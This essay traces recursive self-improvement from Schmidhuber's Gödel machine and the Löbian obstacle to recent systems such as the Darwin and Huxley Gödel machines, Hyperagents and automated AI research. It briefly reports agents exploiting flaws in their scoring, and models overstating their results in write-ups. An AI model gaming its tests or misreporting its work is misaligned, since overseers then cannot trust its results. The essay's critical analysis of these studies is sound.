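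Proof search may also take too long to be useful. Schmidhuber proves that his first searcher is as fast as the best proof technique up to a constant factor, but the factor is one divided by the technique's probability. With 64 possible instructions, a technique only ten instructions long has a probability of $64^{-10}$, so the factor is about $10^{18}$. A computer that executes a billion steps per second could then need more than 30 years of searching for each step the technique takes. Schmidhuber answers that mathematicians increasingly rely on automated proof search, that people also struggle with hard proofs, and that the machine can speed up its searcher once it finds a suitable rewrite. However, the original slow searcher still has to find the first rewrite. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems people should add as axioms to speed up the initial search.

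### Trusting a successor

Another objection concerns logic and would remain even with unlimited computing power. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, considered agents much like Gödel machines. They assumed an agent that departs from a default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose this agent considers replacing itself with a successor that follows the same rule. To conclude that the successor's actions will be at least as good as the default, the agent needs to know both that the successor will depart from the default only with a proof and that whatever the successor proves is true.

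Let $T$ be the axioms and rules that both agents use, and write $\Box_T\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The premise is then

$$\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi.$$

If $\varphi$ is the statement 0 = 1, this means that $T$ never proves a contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, generalizes this result to any $\varphi$: if $T$ proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. If an agent using $T$ could prove in advance that every provable verdict of the form "this action is at least as good as the default" is true, it would therefore prove that verdict for every action, including terrible ones. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the agent from justifying even an obviously safe successor that uses the same proof system.

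Adding trust as an extra axiom creates a worse problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when or by whom. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway, so waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Without the extra axiom, the agent cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

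One partial remedy is a series of proof systems, each able to prove the soundness of only the one below it. An agent that starts with the seventh system can justify only seven rewrites of this kind. Another is an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove the next sound for a restricted class of statements, such as claims that nothing goes wrong up to any given time. This permits endless rewrites, but Fallenstein and Soares could not extend the result to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine has to prove that switching is better than remaining a Gödel machine. If its axioms were inconsistent, a machine that did not switch could prove anything and might by luck adopt the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its axioms consistent.

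The obstacle does not seem to block every rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the problem solver is running a long setup phase when it could earn the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. Even the best policy cannot make up for presses missed during the setup, so the argument for pressing the lever at once does not depend on trusting later proofs. The rewrites that the obstacle could block are those that keep a proof searcher, and Schmidhuber expected these to be common.

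Schmidhuber's published answers to objections do not discuss Löb's theorem. He suggested that probabilistic reasoning avoids some consistency problems, but Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system built to avoid the obstacle ran into nearly the same button paradox. Later work has looked for weaker forms of trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) raises the possibility of restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, which would again leave part of the software fixed.

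Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on building a Gödel machine and described his progress to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had built a system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and internal state, with about 50 million opportunities to do so per second on an ordinary desktop computer. He considered that part of the problem solved. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside it could reason about them, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He did not report any rewrite that the system had proved useful and then made. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until agents based on large language models arrived. Those agents do not prove that a rewrite is useful before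 making it.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. A new search tool might improve one coding agent and hinder another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained. A faster theorem prover would not help, because we lack the axioms needed to derive the tool's effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tries each change and measures the result.

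It starts with one coding agent, a language model surrounded by Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The system uses the parent's records of its own test attempts to propose a new feature, which the parent then adds to a copy of its code. The copy first attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. The best agents go on to 200 tasks. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

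After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing among them. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 per cent.

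Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never helped produce the next ones. Scores rose early, then leveled off below those of the full system. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change made further progress harder. The first version is the kind of control that Schmidhuber's 1994 experiments lacked, and its results support the idea that self-improvement helped. The archive also mattered, since scores in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice fell below the parent's score before recovering.

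Much of the system stays fixed, including the language model, the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model and changing the selection process to future work. As a safety measure, they also suggest exploring a part that the system cannot modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A Gödel machine's proof has to cover all the later changes that a rewrite leads to. The Darwin system relies instead on benchmark scores, which measure only the agent tested. It assumes that agents that are better at coding should also be better at improving themselves, because editing one's own code is a coding task.

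Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), first released in October 2025. They measured how well the estimates that guide the Darwin system predicted the best score among each agent's descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that did not improve, while some weaker agents had successful descendants.

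Their system therefore pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two descendants solve 8 of 20 each, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its two descendants solve 13 of 20 each. A scores better on its own, 60 per cent against 45. But A's family solves 28 of 60 tasks and B's solves 35, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent. It also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test an existing one, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. The pooled estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 when estimates based on more tests were given more weight. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, not far above the 0.44 of an older system called SICA.

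The name refers to a theorem about the quantity that the pooled results estimate, which is the expected performance of the best agent that will descend from a given one. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew this quantity exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every self-modification uses the same amount. Schmidhuber designed the original machine for a single life in which nothing is repeatable and searching for proofs takes time that could have been spent earning reward. The theorem gives a reason to judge agents by their descendants, but it does not extend the Gödel machine's guarantee to a system that only estimates the quantity from past tests.

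With the same starting agent and 800 task attempts each, the systems compared as follows:

| | Starting agent | Darwin | Huxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks (% solved) | 40.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Polyglot (% solved) | 20.3 | 27.1 | 30.5 |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench | – | 1,231 | 517 |
| Processor hours, Polyglot | – | 2,385 | 347 |

Computing time is much lower, though this is partly because tests and modifications run in parallel. The score is only slightly higher, with 34 SWE-bench tasks solved instead of 32.

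### Changing how the changes are made

The Darwin system also has a fixed procedure for turning test records into an instruction about what to improve next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026) that this limits the system, especially outside programming. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. In their system, first presented in March 2026, one editable program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can rewrite itself, including how it studies past results and decides what to change.

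On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the Darwin system. At reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, it did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems, except those that people had adapted to the task. Some of its programs added a lasting memory and a way to track performance across generations.

The most informative experiment took programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They still produced better task agents there, and a further test showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Because the meta agent is the part that makes changes, this is more direct evidence of learning to improve than the earlier systems offered. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that progress speeds itself up. The language models and the evaluation remain fixed.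 The method for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments, although a preliminary experiment tried to improve it automatically.

### When a better score does not carry over

Without proof, a system that selects by test score may select luck. Suppose people fix $N$ agents in advance and give each the same $n$ independent test tasks. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every agent's score lies within

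$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true success rate on tasks of that kind. For 80 agents, 60 tasks and 95 per cent confidence ($\delta$ = 0.05), the margin is 26 percentage points. With 500 tasks it is 9. These are worst-case margins and typical errors are smaller, but the agent with the highest score is also the one most likely to have been lucky.

The guarantee is harder to apply to self-modifying agents because they are not fixed before testing. Each new agent comes from a parent that has seen records of its own attempts at the same tests. To keep the guarantee, $N$ would have to count every program the process could have produced, not only the 80 it did produce. If programs may grow without limit, so does $N$, and the guarantee disappears. In the extreme case, an agent could score perfectly by storing the answers to the test tasks and be no better at anything else.

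The published gains were smaller on wider tests but did not disappear. The best Polyglot agent in the Darwin experiment scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full set. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley system raised its score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, a gain of 8.2 points. On 207 unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by 5.3 points. It also solved one more task than the best agent designed by people when both used the same language model. Such checks work only if the system cannot access the new tasks beforehand or change how they are scored, so at least that part of the evaluation has to stay fixed.

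## Who was first, and whether AI should learn its own learning algorithm

Companies that build self-improving agents now describe their goal as recursive self-improvement (RSI). In his September 2026 note, Schmidhuber points out that the idea is much older. He writes that he "published the first concrete RSI algorithms" in 1987, the year of his diploma thesis.

### One claim under several names

Schmidhuber has made this claim for about a decade. In his 2017 slides, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, he called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". The 2026 note reuses much of the text of his December 2020 history of "metalearning", and it defines "true RSI" in almost the same words he had used to define "true metalearning". In the slides, he called it "radical" learning to learn. The term RSI was already in the slides' subtitle, so he did not adopt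 it only when it became fashionable.

The definition of learning to learn has two parts. People write the initial learning algorithm in a universal programming language, with instructions that can change the algorithm's own code in any computable way. They also put this code in a framework that keeps only useful changes. The definition excludes transfer learning, in which a network trained on one collection of images learns another faster, because the learning algorithm stays the same. Similarly, a student who knows Italian learns Spanish faster without changing how she studies. The definition also excludes tuning a few settings, such as a mutation rate, because the procedure that uses them doesn't change.

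These exclusions are reasonable, but the thesis may not meet the second part of the definition. Schmidhuber's examples of the surrounding framework are the 1994 and 2003 systems, and he conceded in 1994 that the thesis lacked a convincing way to assign credit. On a strict reading, then, his first case of "true" RSI is the self-modifying program.

### What others had before and alongside him

The psychologist Harry Harlow showed in 1949 that animals can learn to learn. He gave monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always hid food. At first they needed many trials to settle on the right object. By the end they usually chose correctly from the second trial on, having learned to use the first as a test. But Harlow had no mechanism for this that anyone could build into a machine.

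The mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement in 1965, when he predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. Two years later, Richard Bellman wrote about "metapolicies", or policies about policies. Schmidhuber credits both and says that his thesis made aspects of their ideas concrete, but he objects that Good had no algorithm.

In his theory of self-reproduction, John von Neumann distinguished between a machine that builds things and the description it follows, which it can copy and vary. John Myhill formalized the idea in 1964. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains that their work clarified how a system could produce ever more complex versions of itself by editing its own description. But the theory dealt with construction and did not include a procedure for learning from data or reward.

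Lenat's EURISKO is the most serious rival, because it was a working program by 1983. It stored its rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could generate, change and test. But Lenat had to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand. In a footnote to his 1994 report, Schmidhuber dismissed EURISKO and every other earlier approach he knew of, writing that each either left essential parts of the system unmodifiable or lacked a convincing way of assigning credit, or both.

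That standard also rules out Schmidhuber's own thesis. The thesis added to EURISKO a plan for applying one search method to itself without end, using reward for the pruning that Lenat did by hand. Unlike EURISKO, it had produced no discoveries.

Paul Utgoff's work on shifting bias, published in 1986, also predates Schmidhuber's. Utgoff's program learned concepts from examples, and when no concept it could express fitted them, it added new terms to its own language. This changed its inductive bias, and Schmidhuber cites it for this in the 1994 report. Utgoff wrote the procedure for adding terms, and the program could not revise it.

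With neural networks, however, the main rivals came after Schmidhuber's thesis but before his self-referential network of 1992. Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued in 1990 that a recurrent network can learn with its weights fixed, because its changing internal activity can carry out a learning algorithm. They showed that such networks could exist, but did not have one discover a learning algorithm from experience. At about the same time, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote the rule for changing a connection as a formula with adjustable numbers and let an optimizer set those numbers. Their method worked on small tasks, but they chose the form of the rule and the optimizer themselves.

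In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, a former student of Schmidhuber's, combined the two ideas with Conwell and Steven Younger. They used gradient descent to train a long short-term memory network on many different quadratic functions of two variables. The trained network could then learn a new function of this kind from examples without changing its weights. According to Schmidhuber's slides, the algorithm it had found learned faster than backpropagation, the usual way to compute weight changes. The network had learned a working learning algorithm, but it could not alter the weights that encoded that algorithm.

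Schmidhuber's thesis is probably the earliest detailed proposal for a learning system that applies the same kind of learning to its own means of improvement, at every level. Earlier programs had already worked on their own methods, and other people gave the first demonstrations of learned learning rules.

### Who gives him credit

The July 2026 survey dates early work on "concrete self-improvement algorithms" to the 1987 thesis, but this is weak support because Schmidhuber co-wrote the survey. Sakana AI goes further, saying that his vision, going back to the thesis, "directly shaped" its systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and The AI Scientist, which automates research from start to finish. His influence on the Darwin Gödel Machine is plain from its name. But the company made this claim while announcing his appointment as chief scientific advisor, and it has a commercial interest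 in the claim. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* presents RSI as one of the company's goals, achievable with modest computing power.

Researchers without that connection do not always start the history with him. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the prospect of self-improving AI to Good in 1965, and its introduction does not mention Schmidhuber's thesis.

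People can reasonably disagree about how much credit a design deserves before anyone has made it work. Schmidhuber gives Good less credit because he had no algorithm, and one could similarly give the thesis less credit because it had no results. Schmidhuber addresses the lack of results indirectly, by noting how expensive computing was in 1987, but cheaper computing would not have filled the gap in credit assignment. He has also made priority claims about other inventions, including the Transformer and generative adversarial networks, and other researchers dispute several of them.

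Another claim concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Irie, Schmidhuber and colleagues write that researchers had long trained networks to learn from sequences of examples, and that this was "rebranded" as in-context learning in 2020. The set-up is the same. A network reads several inputs with their correct labels, then has to label a new one. If its weights stay fixed throughout, whatever it learns from the examples is in its internal activity, as in Cotter and Conwell's argument.

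"Rebranded" is unfair in one respect, because the 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 used the term "meta-learning" and reserved "in-context learning" for what happens within a prompt. GPT-3 was also new in acquiring the ability from predicting ordinary text, whereas Hochreiter and others built their training sequences out of learning tasks. An ordinary language model cannot change its weights while it reads a prompt, so in-context learning does not meet Schmidhuber's definition of "true" meta-learning. If he counts it as meta-learning in a broader sense, he has to count his rivals' systems in that sense too.

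### The case for letting machines find their own methods

Schmidhuber's argument for having machines learn their own learning algorithms has changed little. People designed the most widely used learning algorithms, so a machine that uses one can learn only in the ways its designers thought of, whereas a machine that can rewrite its algorithm could discover new ones. In 2020, Schmidhuber listed learning by analogy, by planning and by setting subgoals as methods that a good meta-learner would find for itself where they helped. He asked whether such machines could keep improving, limited only by computability and physics.

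In a lecture that Serious Science published as *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says that even his most ambitious design can compute nothing that an ordinary computer cannot, and that it is subject to the limits on proof that Gödel discovered. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an interview by Schlak (2026) for Der Spiegel, he describes the physical limits: "The only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power."

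He now wants to move the second of those limits as well. In the 2026 note he writes that full RSI will need self-improving hardware as well as self-improving software. He told Schlak that once robots can operate the machines and tools that only people can operate today, they can build more robots, and the result would be a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves itself. Hardware was the only part of the Gödel machine that it could not rewrite. Robots that build better computers would remove that restriction, although people would still have supplied the original goal.

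The argument's weakness is that it considers what a machine could learn but not how long learning would take. A universal language can express every learning algorithm, including the best one for a given purpose, but the machine still has to find it. A machine that starts from random instructions may take impractically long to find something as good as gradient descent, which is already available.

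### What the freedom costs

Schmidhuber had conceded in 1994 that the larger search puts his system behind conventional algorithms on many simple tasks. He argued that experience may make up for this "in the long run", because the system can exploit regularities that nobody built into it.

Whether a self-modifying learner saves time overall depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a conventional learner needs 100 hours for each task, while a self-modifying learner spends 1,000 hours finding a better way to learn and then needs 80 hours per task. The self-modifying learner catches up after 50 tasks. If there are only 10 tasks, the conventional learner is faster.

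The tasks must also have something in common. Schmidhuber opens the 1994 report by observing that in almost all conceivable worlds nothing can be learned, because the past gives no clue to the future. If three unseen pictures each need a yes or a no, and all eight combinations of answers are equally likely, any method of guessing gets 1.5 right on average, and so does any method of finding better methods. Schmidhuber replies that the real world is unusually regular, possibly because a short algorithm runs it. But conventional learners benefit from regularity too, so his approach has an advantage only if there are regularities that the designers did not know about and that their algorithm cannot exploit. He recommends it for such cases.

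His best illustration of the reply is an experiment with his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver of 2002, which searches for programs and can reuse earlier ones. He first gave it 30 simple tasks, each of which was to write a row of 1s followed by an equally long row of 2s. Then he gave it the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. After about four days, it had a single program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30.

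The solution starts with a few instructions that make pieces of an earlier program more likely to come up in the rest of the search. In Schmidhuber's slides, the probability of this opening is 0.003. Once it has run, the rest of the solution has a probability of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, so the whole has

$$0.003 \times 3 \times 10^{-8} = 9 \times 10^{-11}.$$

Without the opening, the rest would have had a probability of $4 \times 10^{-14}$. The search gives each program time in proportion to its probability, and Schmidhuber estimates that the opening made the search about 1,000 times faster. The system did change how it searched, and the change helped. But he had chosen the earlier tasks, and the instruction for boosting probabilities was one of 61 supplied by people.

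A machine can use both learning algorithms written by people and ones it learns itself. Schmidhuber notes in the 1994 report that the instructions in his system could be whole learning algorithms written by people, such as a method for training neural networks. The machine would then start with what people know and look for better ways to use it. Today's self-improving agents do much the same, since they start from a trained language model and working code.

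### Learned rules and automated researchers

The best recent evidence that a learned algorithm can beat hand-made ones comes from work by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in *Nature* in 2025. An agent that learns from reward normally follows an update rule that people designed. In this work, a second network set the targets that the agent's actions and predictions moved towards. The researchers trained many agents on 57 Atari games and used gradient descent to adjust the second network so that agents following its rule earned more reward.

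On those games, the resulting rule reached a typical score of 13.86, where 1 is human performance, and outperformed the best rules designed by people. It also did better than established methods on the ProcGen games, which were not used to discover it. Schmidhuber's own group had used a related approach in 2020 with MetaGenRL, which learned rules that worked in environments quite different from those used in training.

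This supports half of Schmidhuber's case. A machine found a better learning algorithm than people had found, and the advantage carried over to new tasks. But people designed the second network and the outer training. The outer training improved the rule, and an agent that uses the finished rule cannot change it.

Other systems have AI models do researchers' work of writing and testing changes to code. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI had an agent rewrite the code of a research agent, and kept each rewrite that raised the score on hidden tests. The agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and they kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's own agent, which people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, it exploited flaws in its scoring in 32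 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for the initial agent and 39 per cent for the human-built one.

Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but in the main run the company's own agent made the changes to a separate agent and itself stayed the same throughout. When they gave that job to one of the improved agents, it also produced useful rewrites, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job better. The language models and the rule for accepting changes were also fixed.

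AI companies use the term in another sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines RSI as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says that this has not happened yet. In September the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its model research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The figure measures who does the work, not how much better the resulting learning algorithms are or whether Claude thought of them.

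A model that does such research changes the code that will train a later model but not its own weights, whereas Schmidhuber's self-referential network changes its own weights as it runs. The 26 per cent is therefore evidence that AI can take over part of the work of designing learning algorithms, but it provides little evidence about whether networks should rewrite themselves. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak in June that people still have two important jobs: deciding which part of the code the AI should improve, and checking the results, because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own work. Schmidhuber expects future models to overcome such barriers.

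*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a learning method on their own. Agents had to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper that introduced it. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is the problem Yang described.

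This evidence covers one method and a handful of models, which are already out of date. Two newer models did better, but they had been exposed to the human method beforehand, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.
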